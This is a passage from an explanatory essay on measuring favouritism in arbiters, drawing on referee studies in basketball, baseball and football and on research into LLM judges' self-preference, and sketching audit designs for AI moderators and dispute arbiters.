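His simulations gave each type of violation its own error rate because even impartial referees would make more errors in favour of a team that commits more of the violations they often miss. The home side gained about 146 decisions over eight seasons, about 142 of them in the seasons 2015 to 2019. The estimate for 2020 to 2022 was about 9, which is well within the range of chance. (The figures don't add up exactly because he simulated the periods separately.) The absence of crowds at many games in the later period is an obvious possible explanation for the drop, but that period also included games with crowds, and in 2020 the league began to let coaches challenge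 one call per game.

Some players also gained more than chance would predict. Pelechrinis tested 106 players and found a significant gain for 12. Chance alone would produce at least that many only about 0.7% of the time. The 12 included Chris Paul and Dwyane Wade but not LeBron James or several other stars, so fame can't fully explain the gains. Seven players had a significant loss, but chance alone would produce at least that many 28% of the time.

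We can't calculate a false positive rate from these reviews, because nobody can count the times a referee correctly called nothing, which include every second without a violation. Pelechrinis instead used precision, the share of calls that were right, and recall, the share of real violations that referees called. Precision was above 95% and recall about 80%, so most mistakes were missed violations. For fouls, the reviewers found 210 wrong calls and 1,399 missed calls. Counts of called fouls, such as those Price and Wolfers used, therefore leave out most of the errors. This may affect the result, since Pelechrinis cites a study by Mocan and Osborne-Christenson that found favouritism towards the referees' own group in missed fouls but not in wrongly called ones.

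### Why appeals are a poor sample

In 2026, Major League Baseball began to let batters, pitchers and catchers challenge ball and strike calls, which a camera system then checks. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. Blum (2026), in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, reports the success rate for the full regular season. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* breaks down 4,452 of the season's challenges by who made them:

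| Challenger | Challenges | Overturned calls | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catcher | 2,296 | 1,363 | 59.4% |
| Batter | 2,064 | 978 | 47.4% |
| Pitcher | 92 | 32 | 34.8% |

The 54% success rate doesn't mean that umpires get most pitches wrong, because players challenge the calls they think are mistaken. Nor does the gap between catchers and batters show that umpires are harder on the fielding side. Catchers could win more often even if umpires treated both sides alike, because they may be better at spotting mistakes. Suppose umpires make 100 wrong calls against each side. Catchers challenge 60 of theirs, along with 40 correct calls, and win 60% of the time. Batters challenge 45 of theirs, along with 50 correct calls, and win 47% of the time.

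Success rates can also change without any change in the umpiring. Blum (2026), in *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason*, reports that batters won 29 of 51 challenges (57%) in the first 25 playoff games, up from 49% in the regular season. The standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the rise may be luck. If it is real, batters may have become better at choosing which calls to contest.

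Baseball can avoid the problem because its cameras track every pitch. The league's statistics site, Baseball Savant, counts every wrong call against a player whose team still had a challenge left. An analyst can therefore study all of these errors, including the ones players didn't challenge.

Appeals against an AI moderator have the same selection problem, and moderation has no equivalent of the cameras used in sport. People appeal only if they notice the decision, know how to contest it and think it worth the trouble, and groups of users may differ in all of these. A group that appeals only its strongest cases will win a larger share of its appeals even if the moderator errs equally often with every group. Appeals also miss most errors in the user's favour, since someone whose abusive post stays up has no reason to object. In baseball, by contrast, every wrong call hurts a team that can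 challenge it. To measure error rates by group, a platform needs reviewers to re-examine a random sample of all its decisions.

### Tasks with an answer key

A program can check some of the answers that LLM judges assess. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used maths problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming exercises in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. To measure errors, Chen and colleagues kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer.

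On the maths problems, about 97% of the votes that Qwen2.5-72B cast for itself were right. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still voted for itself 86% of the time. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference, and its rate is a false positive rate for the judge's own side. The two figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong when the other answer is right. Suppose it is right in 960 of 1,000 pairs. If it votes for itself in 950 of those and in 34 of the other 40, then 97% of its votes for itself are correct, but it has voted for 85% of its wrong answers. On maths and factual questions, the more capable models had higher rates of harmful self-preference.

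Reading these rates as favouritism assumes that the judge would have spotted the same mistake in someone else's answer. This is doubtful, because a model that couldn't solve a problem may not recognise the correct solution either. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested the assumption by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model and keeping the opposing answer the same. Their measure is

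self-preference = probability of voting for its own wrong answer − probability of voting for another model's wrong answer

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained on average. The results varied a great deal between judges:

| Judge | Task | Probability of voting for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
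| Qwen2.5-72B | Facts | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Maths | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Facts | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Facts | 18.7% | −12.6 points |

The average doesn't mean that self-preference is negligible, because it combines many judges that show none, or that slightly prefer the other model's errors, with a few that show a lot. More than a third of Qwen2.5-72B's figure for maths remained after the correction, although it is based on only 20 problems. All of these models are now old, and the correction will probably stay useful for longer than the figures.

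The corrected test itself assumes that the two wrong answers are equally bad, but one might be a subtle slip and the other obvious nonsense. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis twice, once using only substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge and once using only models of similar ability. Both gave consistent results, with more uncertainty.

The correction also weakens the evidence for one proposed remedy, having judges write out their reasoning before they vote. Chen and colleagues found that judges who did this voted for their own mistakes less often. When Roytburg and colleagues used the substitute answers as a baseline, they found no consistent benefit, and some Qwen judges showed more self-preference. A likely reason is that reasoning helps a judge solve the problem, which makes it less likely to vote for any wrong answer, including its own, but does not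 necessarily make it less partial.

We don't know how far these results apply to disputes without an answer key. Chen and colleagues expect self-preference to persist in subjective tasks because it comes from how models are built and trained, but that doesn't tell us how much to expect. In Roytburg and colleagues' data, the correction removed about 99% of the apparent self-preference in maths but only 79% in general instruction-following and 68% in a test of truthfulness. More favouritism may therefore remain where quality is harder to check, though the standard for those tasks was itself a majority vote of three LLMs.

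### Human scores

For summaries and advice, the usual substitute for an answer key is a human score. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers that nine models gave to 596 prompts. Three trained people rated each answer on six criteria, such as completeness and helpfulness, and the same nine models rated them too. The regression was

judge's score = judge's baseline + criterion's baseline + slope × human score + self-preference + family preference + error

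The self-preference term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family term only when a related model did. Each judge has its own slope, because some judges respond more strongly than others to the differences in quality that people see. A judge shows self-preference if it scores its own answers higher than you would expect from their human ratings.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were small, but the scores were close together, with most averages between 0.90 and 1. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that a gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about as large as the self-preference they measured, so the choice of judge could decide which model ranked first.

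This method assumes that, favouritism aside, the judge and the human raters apply the same standards. If a judge scores long answers higher than people do, and also writes long answers, its bias towards length will look like self-preference. Controlling for length barely changed the estimates, but judges and people could also differ on qualities that are harder to measure.

It also assumes that the human scores are reliable, but these were not very reliable. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.28. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but nearly all the scores were high, so they would often have agreed by chance. The whole estimate depends on these scores, whereas Awuni and colleagues needed human verdicts only as a check.

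Random error in the human scores doesn't simply average out. It makes the regression correct too little for real differences in quality, and the remainder ends up in the self-preference term. Let *r* be the share of the variation in human scores that reflects real quality, and let *D* be the amount by which the judge's own answers are truly better than the others. Then

estimated self-preference = true self-preference + slope × (1 − *r*) × *D*

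With a slope of 1, *r* = 0.6 and *D* = 10 points, a judge with no self-preference appears to favour itself by 4 points. If its answers are 10 points worse than the others, it appears to disfavour itself by 4 points.

The estimates partly fit this pattern. They were positive for strong models such as GPT-4o and negative for Llama 3 8B, one of the two weakest. But the estimate was also positive for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older models in the set, which is harder to explain this way. The main findings also held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from unrelated LLMs. Noise probably accounts for some of the measured self-preference, but not all of it.

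### Calibration on a labelled subset

Human ratings of every answer are expensive. It is cheaper to collect trusted labels for a small subset and use them to correct the judge's scores on the rest. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) first estimate the average label for each judge score. They then use a small labelled sample from each system being evaluated to test whether the corrected scores are right on average for that system. If they aren't, the evaluator can recalibrate or report no score.

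The method was tested on five systems' answers to 4,961 prompts. With labels for 5% of the data, it put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order, at a fourteenth of the cost. Without the correction, the 95% confidence intervals around the judge's scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. The corrected scores for one system, which was deliberately unhelpful, were much too high, but the test on its own labelled sample detected the error.

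That test checks whether scores and labels are related in the same way for every system, but not whether the labels are right. Landesberg and Narayan took their labels from GPT-5, so their results show that the method cheaply reproduces GPT-5's labels, including any favouritism in them.

An auditor looking for hidden partiality can run the same test separately for parties A and B. The auditor draws random cases from each party, obtains trusted labels for them, and averages the arbiter's score minus the label. General leniency raises both averages equally, so A's average minus B's estimates the extra favour to A.

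### When the standard is noisy or tilted

If the standard is another LLM judge, it may be less accurate for one side than for the other. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out the consequences for companies that use a judge to compare a new version of a product with the old one, and the same algebra applies to two parties. Sensitivity is the share of good work that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad work that it fails. If a share *p* of one side's work is good, then

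pass rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

When the judge is equally accurate for both sides, the gap it measures between their pass rates is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the multiplier is 0.85, so a true gap of 2 points appears as a gap of 1.7 points in the same direction.

If 65% of A's work and 63% of B's is good, and the judge's sensitivity for A falls to 0.87, the pass rates become 58.30% for A and 58.55% for B. A's real lead of 2 points becomes a deficit of 0.25. Collecting more cases would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. An arbiter that correctly passed 2 points more of A's work would appear by this standard to favour A by 2.25 points.

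Trusted labels for cases from both sides can put an upper limit on the distortion in the measured gap. Schultzberg shows that the distortion is never larger than the difference between the sides in sensitivity or in specificity, whichever is larger. If labelled samples show that neither differs by more than 3 points, a measured gap of 5 points must at least have the right direction.

Even a standard that is equally accurate for both sides can make a perfect arbiter look partial. Suppose A and B each make 100 claims, of which 80 of A's and 40 of B's are valid. The arbiter decides every claim correctly, and an auditor compares its decisions with those of a reviewer who gets 10% of valid claims and 10% of invalid claims wrong. The reviewer classes 26 of A's claims as invalid, including 8 valid ones that the arbiter approved, so the arbiter's apparent false positive rate for A is 31%. The reviewer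 classes 58 of B's claims as invalid, and the arbiter approved 4 of them, or 7%. The arbiter therefore appears over four times as lenient towards A's invalid claims as towards B's. The same effect makes a strong model appear to favour its own outputs when its judgements are compared with noisy human scores.

A standard that shares the arbiter's bias hides that bias. If the NBA's reviewers also gave famous players the benefit of the doubt, they would record the referees' favours as correct decisions, and Pelechrinis's count would leave them out. Cameras don't have this problem, but a second language model may well have it, because it is trained on much the same text as the arbiter.

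### Disputes without a correct answer

Baseball is unusual because cameras can measure the location of even the closest pitch. Many disputes have nothing comparable to measure. Two competent people can apply the same rule and disagree about whether a delay was reasonable or an essay persuasive. In other cases a correct answer exists, but the decision prevents anyone from learning it. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Sometimes the only standard is the opinion of another arbiter, such as an appeal court, which may have biases of its own.

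Auditors can restrict the test to cases on which independent experts agree, but those tend to be the easy ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 disputes, a test on the clear cases would find no errors, because the arbiter favoured A only in the close calls. Finding no errors in clear cases is therefore weak evidence of impartiality in close ones. Errors that keep helping one side, in cases of similar difficulty, are much stronger evidence of partiality.

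Without a correct answer, an auditor can still claim that an arbiter treats a party better than other arbiters do in the same cases, or that a party wins more often under one name than another when nothing else changes. Either claim can be true regardless of who should have won, but the auditor can't say how many verdicts were wrong.

Many disputes also contain parts that an auditor can check. Chen and colleagues note that a persuasive essay includes factual claims, and so does a verdict. An arbiter may misquote a contract, overlook a document or add up the damages wrongly. If it overlooks 6% of the relevant documents from B and 3% of those from A, and the documents are equally long and clear, the auditor has evidence of partiality without deciding who should have won.

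## What do sudden changes in crowds, rules or technology reveal?

Even when nobody knows the correct decision, an analyst can check whether an arbiter decides differently when something irrelevant changes, such as the noise of a football crowd. Referees show more yellow cards, which are formal warnings, to away teams than to home teams, but that doesn't prove crowds influence them, because away teams may foul more. Comparing large crowds with small ones doesn't isolate the crowd's influence either. Scoppa (2020) points out in *Social Pressure in the Stadiums* that crowd size depends on how good the teams are, which also affects the match. The analyst needs a natural experiment, in which the crowd disappears for a reason unrelated to the teams.

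Some Italian football clubs suddenly lost their home crowds in February 2007. After fans of Catania and Palermo rioted and a police officer died, the government began to enforce stadium safety rules that most clubs had ignored. Clubs whose grounds fell short had to play at home without spectators. In *Behavior under Social Pressure*, Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks (2007) compared 21 of these matches in the top two divisions with about 560 others from the same season. They left out Catania's closed home games because the riot might have affected that club in other ways.

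### A worked example with yellow cards

These are the average numbers of yellow cards per match:

| | With spectators | Without spectators | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home team | 2.45 | 1.95 | −0.50 |
| Away team | 2.84 | 1.71 | −1.13 |
| Home minus away | −0.39 | +0.24 | +0.63 |

Both sides got fewer cards in empty stadiums, perhaps because players are less aggressive without an audience. Cards fell by 0.50 per match for home teams and by 1.13 for away teams. An analyst who looked only at away teams would attribute their whole drop to the referees. Difference-in-differences removes the part of the change that both sides share: −0.50 − (−1.13) = 0.63. Without a crowd, home teams' cards rose by 0.63 per match relative to away teams' cards.

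A regression gives the same answer:

cards = a + b × home + c × empty + d × (home × empty) + error

"Home" is 1 for the home team and 0 for the visitors, and "empty" is 1 for a match without spectators and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b (−0.39) is the usual home gap, c (−1.13) is the change for away teams, and d (0.63) is the effect of interest. In this form, the analyst can add a baseline for each referee and team.

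The calculation assumes that anything else that changed along with the crowd changed the number of cards by the same amount for home and away teams. If it reduced both sides' cards by the same percentage instead, the gap would narrow without any change in favouritism. The total number of cards fell by 31%, and a 31% fall on both sides would have reduced the gap from 0.39 to 0.27. That accounts for 0.12 of the 0.63 cards, but an equal percentage fall can't explain why home teams ended up with more cards than away teams.

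As with the NBA crews, the calculation can't show which side the referees had been treating differently, so the analyst can't use away teams as an unaffected comparison group.

The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 21 closed matches, in which home teams received 41 yellow cards and away teams 36. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 0.02 to 1.24. When Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks added baselines for referees and teams, the estimate hardly changed (0.61) but was no longer statistically significant. The evidence on fouls is stronger. In closed matches, referees called 1.17 more fouls per match against home teams and 2.79 fewer against away teams, a difference of 3.96 with a standard error of 0.99. The estimate for red cards, which send a player off, depends on a single card in the closed matches.

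Players may also have behaved differently. Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks tested this with placebo outcomes, which shouldn't change if the proposed explanation is right. They found no significant change in shots on or off target, tackles, tackle success, passing accuracy or possession. But they had data on the last four only for the top division, which hosted just seven of the closed matches. They estimate that home teams made 2.8 more tackles relative to their visitors, with a confidence interval from about 6 fewer to 12 more. The test therefore can't rule out that rougher play by home teams caused some of the extra fouls.

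### The empty stadiums of 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic emptied stadiums on a much larger scale. *Causal effects of an absent crowd on performances and refereeing decisions* (Bryson, Dolton and colleagues, 2021) covers 6,481 matches from the 2019–20 season in 17 countries, 1,498 of them without spectators. The main comparison stays within one season because leagues often change their rules and their instructions to referees between seasons. The regression gives each home team, away team and referee its own baseline and controls for ordinary variation in attendance.

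| Outcome per match | Change without a crowd | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Away team's yellow cards | −0.22 | −0.34 to −0.10 |
| Home team's yellow cards | +0.10 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| Yellow cards, home minus away | +0.32 | 0.18 to 0.46 |
| Goals, home minus away | −0.06 | −0.20 to 0.07 |
| Chance of a home win | −2.6 points | about −7 to +1 |

Bryson and colleagues think the referees probably changed, rather than the players, because the card gap changed and the scores didn't. The estimates for goals are too imprecise to support this. Home teams normally outscore visitors by about 0.35 goals in Scoppa's data, and the interval around the goal estimate includes a loss of more than half of that advantage. When Bryson and colleagues added the four previous seasons, the effect on the card gap stayed at 0.33, but the estimate for results became a fall of 8.7 percentage points in the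 chance of a home win. The choice of comparison matches therefore affects the finding on results but has little effect on the finding on cards.

The effect did not change detectably with the number of closed matches that teams and referees had already taken part in. If it had come from the strangeness of an empty ground, which was a real possibility in Italy because closed matches were rare there, it should have faded as they got used to playing without fans.

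Scoppa studied about 35,000 matches from ten seasons in Germany, Spain, England, Italy and Portugal, 917 of them without spectators. Without spectators, the home side's average lead fell from 0.50 points per match to 0.28 (a win earns three points and a draw one), and its lead in goals almost halved. Fouls, cards and penalties, which usually favour the home side, became nearly even. He may have found a clear effect on results partly because he also compared the closed matches with earlier seasons.

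*Home-bias in referee decisions* (Endrich and Gesche, 2020) found that home teams in Germany's top two divisions lost some of their advantage in fouls and cards when the fans were gone. According to Bryson and colleagues, these estimates imply one extra foul per match against the home team relative to the visitors. Each foul usually leads to about 0.1 yellow cards, and the card gap in Germany changed by nearly half a card, so the extra foul would explain only about a fifth of the change. Either referees became more willing to card home players for similar fouls, or the home players' fouls got worse, and that would explain the rest.

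Endrich and Gesche also found that the effect was concentrated in matches where the away team had little support. The missing crowd would have been most one-sided in those matches, so this fits the idea that crowds put pressure on referees. General disruption from the pandemic wouldn't obviously produce the same pattern.

Players' behaviour also changed without crowds, at least in larger samples than the Italian one. *How does spectator presence affect football?* (Wunderlich, Weigelt and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than 40,000 matches, over 1,000 of them without spectators. Without spectators, away teams no longer received more fouls, yellow cards or red cards than home teams. But the home side's lead in shots and shots on target also shrank significantly, even though outcomes of this kind had served as placebos in the Italian study. When home teams attack less, away teams have less reason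 to foul, so they could have received fewer cards even from a referee who ignored the crowd. The fall in the home advantage itself was not significant, so Wunderlich and colleagues doubt that spectators are its main cause.

A systematic review, *The impact of crowd effects on home advantage of football matches*, lists many studies in which the bias against away teams shrank without crowds. It also describes a study by Kai Fischer of three German Bundesliga seasons that found no evidence of fairer refereeing, and suggests that a small sample and differences between leagues may explain this result. The agreement among the other studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of them analysed the same matches. For example, the data used by Bryson and colleagues included all the matches from three separate studies of Germany.

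The studies also differ on which side the referees had treated differently. Bryson and colleagues found mainly that away teams received fewer cards. *No Fans–No Pressure* reports that yellow cards for fouls rose for home teams and did not change significantly for away teams. It concludes that referees normally favour home teams without penalising away teams.

### How much depends on the model

Benz and Lopez (2020), in *Estimating the change in soccer's home advantage during the Covid-19 pandemic*, were more sceptical. Most earlier studies had pooled their leagues, as if the crowd mattered equally everywhere. Most had also used linear regression, although goals and cards are small whole numbers. Benz and Lopez analysed 17 European leagues separately over five seasons with a form of Poisson regression, which is designed for counts. Their model for goals was

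log(expected home goals) = league average + home advantage + home attack + weakness of away defence

log(expected away goals) = league average + away attack + weakness of home defence

The model used separate values for home advantage before and after the shutdown. In Germany's top division, playing at home raised a team's expected goals by 27% before the shutdown and lowered them by about 2% after it (0.239 and −0.024 on the log scale).

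The advantage in goals fell in 11 leagues and rose in six, including the top divisions of England and Italy. Even within Germany, it collapsed in the first division and rose slightly in the second. This variation is a reason for caution about small samples. *No Home Bias in Ghost Games* (Dilger and Vischer, 2022) compared 83 German matches without fans with 83 earlier ones between the same teams, and found that home wins fell from 48.2% to 32.5%. Bryson and colleagues found a much smaller fall across the top three German divisions, from 40.8% to 39.2%.

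Benz and Lopez found a smaller home advantage on yellow cards in 15 of the 17 leagues. They still called their findings mixed, because the probability of a decline exceeded 90% in only seven leagues for goals and five for cards. But each league had only 58 to 198 matches after the restart, so some variation between leagues is inevitable. If crowds made no difference and each league were equally likely to move either way, 11 or more of the 17 would show a decline about 17% of the time, so the results for goals are inconclusive. Fifteen or more would do so only about 0.1% of the time, so the results for cards support the other studies.

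The choice of model affected their estimates. A heated match tends to bring cards for both teams. Their preferred model allowed for this and gave a 38% probability that the home advantage in cards had fallen in the English Premier League. When they treated the two teams' cards as independent, the probability dropped below 8%. In their typical league, the home advantage in goals fell from 0.32 to 0.24 per match, or 23%. They contrast this with the 48% fall that McCarrick and colleagues estimated from 15 pooled leagues.

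Benz and Lopez also simulated 1,800 seasons with a known home advantage. On average, linear regression missed it by roughly half a goal, about six times the error of their own method. This result probably has little bearing on the other studies, because it seems to come from how Benz and Lopez set up their linear model. They gave each team one baseline for home games and another for away games, and took the regression's constant as the home advantage. In such a model the constant usually applies to one reference team, so it depends heavily on that team's 38 games instead of using all 380 equally. The errors had no consistent direction, as expected from an imprecise estimate. Bryson and colleagues estimated a change across all teams, and they got nearly the same results for cards with Poisson regression.

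A more serious objection is that other things besides the crowd changed in 2020. Teams could use five substitutes instead of three, and players had gone months without normal training. Scoppa argues that such changes should affect home and away teams alike. Benz and Lopez reply that the restrictions differed between countries and could explain why the leagues diverged. No single study of 2020 can settle this, but the Italian matches help because they show a similar shift in cards and fouls in a year without a pandemic.

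### When a machine takes over the calls

When the Korean baseball league automated ball and strike calls in 2024, the arbiter changed but the crowd remained. In a study described by Popular Science, Jimin Song, Richard Paulsen and colleagues compared players' statistics from that season with those from the year before. Star hitters struck out more often, reached base less often and earned fewer walks, which send a batter to first base after four balls. Their broader hitting statistics declined less, which suggests that the calls had changed more than the players' skill had.

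The researchers found no such pattern for star pitchers. They suggest that pitchers' results may vary too much from year to year, or that pitchers had fewer opportunities to show a decline. The result doesn't show that umpires had treated star pitchers neutrally. Kim and King's study of American umpires found that umpires favoured well-known pitchers.

The losses among hitters don't prove earlier favouritism either, because the strike zone changed. Lee, Han and Ko (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of the Automatic Ball-Strike System in Professional Baseball*, examined pitches from 2,515 Korean games between 2021 and mid-2024. From 2023 to 2024, the share of pitches called strikes rose from 57% to 80% just inside the top of the official zone and fell from 10.5% to 0.6% just below the zone. Yet batters still swung at pitches near the inside edges of the zone about as often as before. Any batter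 who usually let high pitches go by would have had more strikes called under the automatic system. If stars do this more than other batters, the switch would have hurt them more even if umpires had never favoured them.

Cho and Lee dealt with this problem better by comparing pitches in similar locations, and they also found that calls favoured star hitters slightly. Umpires probably did give star hitters a small advantage, but season totals measure it poorly. Neither study shows the umpires' reasons.

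The switch also removed a difference unrelated to fame. Lee and colleagues found that in 2021 and 2022, umpires called fewer strikes on inside pitches to left-handed batters than to right-handed ones. Under the machine, the difference was not statistically significant. The umpire's viewing angle may have caused the earlier gap, but the gap still favoured left-handed batters over right-handed ones.

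### What could serve as the shock for an AI arbiter?

Companies often update their AI models, stop showing them who the parties are, or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any case. Each change has a date, so researchers could compare decisions before and after it, as they compare matches with and without spectators. However, no published field study appears to have used such a change to measure favouritism in a working AI arbiter. The closest studies were in the laboratory, where Sunkavalli had two versions of a model mark the same essays, and Bone and colleagues compared models before and after post-training.

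A model update reveals less about favouritism than the Korean switch, because the Korean system measures where the ball went, while a new language model may have biases of its own. Suppose large firms win 55% of close disputes under the old version and 51% under the new one. The drop could mean that the old version favoured large firms or that the new one is biased against them.

An update can also change how strict the arbiter is, which can look like favouritism when the outcome is pass or fail. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and the new version takes 5 marks off every essay. If 20% of school A's essays had scored from 60 to 64 and 5% of school B's had, A's pass rate falls by 20 percentage points and B's by 5. Difference-in-differences then shows a shift of 15 percentage points against A, although every essay lost the same number of marks. Comparing scores instead of pass rates avoids this.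 If the arbiter gives only verdicts, the auditor has to compare cases that were about equally close to the pass mark.

Removing a particular source of pressure gives a clearer answer than an update does. An AI arbiter hears no crowd, but it may receive other information that pushes it towards one side:

| In football | For an AI arbiter | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The crowd's reactions | Votes, follower counts or star ratings shown with the case | Delete them from the case file |
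| Players arguing with the referee | A user who repeats a demand or objects to a draft ruling | Show the arbiter one statement from each side |
| The host club's influence | Instructions from the operator, the company that runs the arbiter | Use neutral instructions |

The last row matters because the host club is still present when the stadium is empty. *Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure* (2024) covers ten seasons of Europe's five leading men's leagues and reports that the host club's organisation influences referees, with more successful clubs benefiting more. The study found no sign of corruption, since the favouritism was unrelated to the referees' later careers. Similarly, an AI moderator that no longer sees follower counts may still have instructions to avoid upsetting important customers.

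It therefore helps to remove the pressures one at a time, as happened by accident in Argentina. Fioravanti, Delbianco and Tohmé (2023), in *Visitors Out!*, studied 7,261 matches there. The authorities banned away fans in 2013 after a death, and the pandemic later removed the home fans as well for 103 matches. Across all teams, the home side scored about 0.3 more goals than the visitors on average, and the ban on away fans didn't change this significantly. Without any fans, the home side scored an average of 0.17 fewer goals than the visitors. The study measured only goals and wins, so it can't separate the referees' response from the players'.

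Some pressures are hard to remove cleanly. A model may infer a famous company's identity from the facts of the dispute even when its name is removed. A user who objects to a draft ruling may be pointing out a real mistake, so deleting the objection could remove evidence. The auditor could instead compare objections that add a new fact with objections that only repeat the demand.

### Separating the arbiter's response from the parties'

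Football analysts can't replay a match without its crowd. The nearest equivalent is an experiment by Nevill, Balmer and Williams (2002), cited by Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks, in which English referees judged recorded tackles. Those who heard the crowd called 15.5% fewer fouls against the home team than those who watched in silence. Both groups saw the same tackles, so only their judgement could differ. But the referees were watching a screen, and the crowd couldn't react to their decisions.

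An auditor can replay an AI arbiter's real cases. Suppose a platform stops showing its AI moderator how many followers an account has. Before the change, the moderator removes 20% of reported posts from large accounts and 26% of those from small ones. Afterwards it removes 23% and 25%, so the gap narrows by 4 points. The auditor then runs the old posts through the same model with the follower counts deleted, and the gap narrows by 3 points. This means 3 of the 4 points come from the moderator, and the other comes from changes in what people posted or reported, or from chance.

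The replay requires the platform to keep the complete case files and access to the same model version. It can't show how people respond to the change, so field data are still useful. For example, owners of large accounts may post more carefully if they learn that the moderator no longer sees their follower counts.

### A possible field study

An online marketplace that uses a language model to settle refund disputes could run such a study at little extra cost. Suppose the case file shows the seller's annual sales, and the company plans to remove that figure. It could remove the figure first in ten of its 20 regions, chosen at random, and use the other ten as a comparison group. Choosing at random improves on the Italian case, where the closed stadiums belonged to clubs with deficient grounds.

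The data would be every dispute from the six months before and after the deletion, with the text the model received, the verdict, the amount claimed and the seller's sales. The company would have to keep the model and the rest of the prompt unchanged throughout, since an update in the middle would be a second shock. Here is what the shares of disputes won by sellers might look like:

| Regions | Large sellers, before | Small sellers, before | Large sellers, after | Small sellers, after | Change in gap |
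|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure deleted | 60% | 52% | 55% | 53% | −6 points |
| Figure kept | 59% | 52% | 58% | 52% | −1 point |

The large sellers' lead fell from 8 points to 2 in regions where the company deleted the figure and from 7 points to 6 elsewhere, so the deletion reduced the lead by an estimated 5 points. Each percentage is based on 5,000 disputes, which would give a standard error of about 2 points if the disputes were independent. But disputes within a region share local conditions, so the auditor should also run a permutation test that randomly reassigns the deletion among the 20 regions.

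Placebo outcomes would help rule out other explanations. The arbiter does not control the amount claimed, the number of complaints against large sellers or the share of buyers who attach a photograph. If these changed more in the regions without the figure, buyers or sellers probably began to behave differently. The company may also settle some disputes by a fixed rule, without the model, such as refunds for parcels the seller never sent. A similar 5-point shift in those disputes would mean that something other than the model's judgement had changed.

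The auditor could also check how much the gap changes by chance. *Losing the Home Field Advantage When Playing Behind Closed Doors During COVID-19* describes a way to do this for football. Germany had 83 matches without spectators, so the method draws 83 random matches with spectators from earlier seasons and calculates the same statistics for them. In the marketplace, the auditor could pretend the deletion happened on various earlier dates and see how often a 5-point change appeared anyway.

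If the effect passed these tests, it would show that the model had been using the sales figure to large sellers' advantage. Whether that was favouritism depends on the marketplace's rules. A seller's history of upheld complaints might be legitimate evidence in a dispute, but it is hard to see why sales volume would be. The company should decide which information counts as evidence before looking at the results.

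## In which decisions does favouritism gather?

An arbiter can show favouritism only where the rules leave a choice, and it matters most where that choice could change the result. A football referee can't give the home side a goal for a shot that plainly missed, but the referee alone decides how much injury time to add at the end of each half for injuries, substitutions and other stoppages. Those extra minutes can decide the match when the score is close.

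### Injury time in Spain

*Favoritism under social pressure* (Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast, 2005) studied 750 matches from two seasons of Spain's top division, 1994–95 and 1998–99. More injury time helps whichever side is behind, so a referee who wanted to help the home side would add less when it led by a goal and more when it trailed by one.

Referees added 2.93 minutes on average at the end of a match. They added about 2.1 minutes when the home side led by one goal, 29% less than average, and about 4.0 minutes when it trailed by one, 35% more than average. The gap of about 1.88 minutes between the two comes from the 268 matches with a one-goal margin.

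Garicano and colleagues then ran two falsification tests, which, like placebo outcomes, look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. Both used situations in which referees had the same power over the clock but much less reason to use it. The first was injury time at the end of the first half, when an extra minute matters little because another 45 are still to come. The second was matches with a two-goal margin, which an extra minute will seldom overturn. They found no such bias in either.

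Neither test rules out honest timekeeping. Visitors protecting a one-goal lead in the last minutes have a strong reason to waste time, and a fair referee would add it back. They have less reason to waste time before half-time or when two goals ahead. If visitors waste more time than home teams in the same position, a neutral referee would produce the same pattern.

Between the two seasons, the league began awarding three points for a win instead of two, while a draw still earned one. A home side that conceded a late equaliser now lost two points instead of one, so an early final whistle was worth twice as much to it. Garicano and colleagues found that the referees' bias changed in line with the new rewards. This is evidence that stakes affect bias, although Spanish refereeing may have changed in other ways during those four years.

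The bias was also larger in front of larger crowds, but smaller when a larger share of the seats was filled. Garicano and colleagues took a fuller stadium as a sign that more visiting fans were present. They concluded that referees were trying to satisfy the crowd.

### The crowd or the club?

Békés, Borza and Fleck re-examined injury time with much more data in *Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure*. They used 6,667 matches from Europe's five leading leagues in which one goal separated the teams after 90 minutes. Referees added 12.4 seconds more when the home side trailed than when it led.

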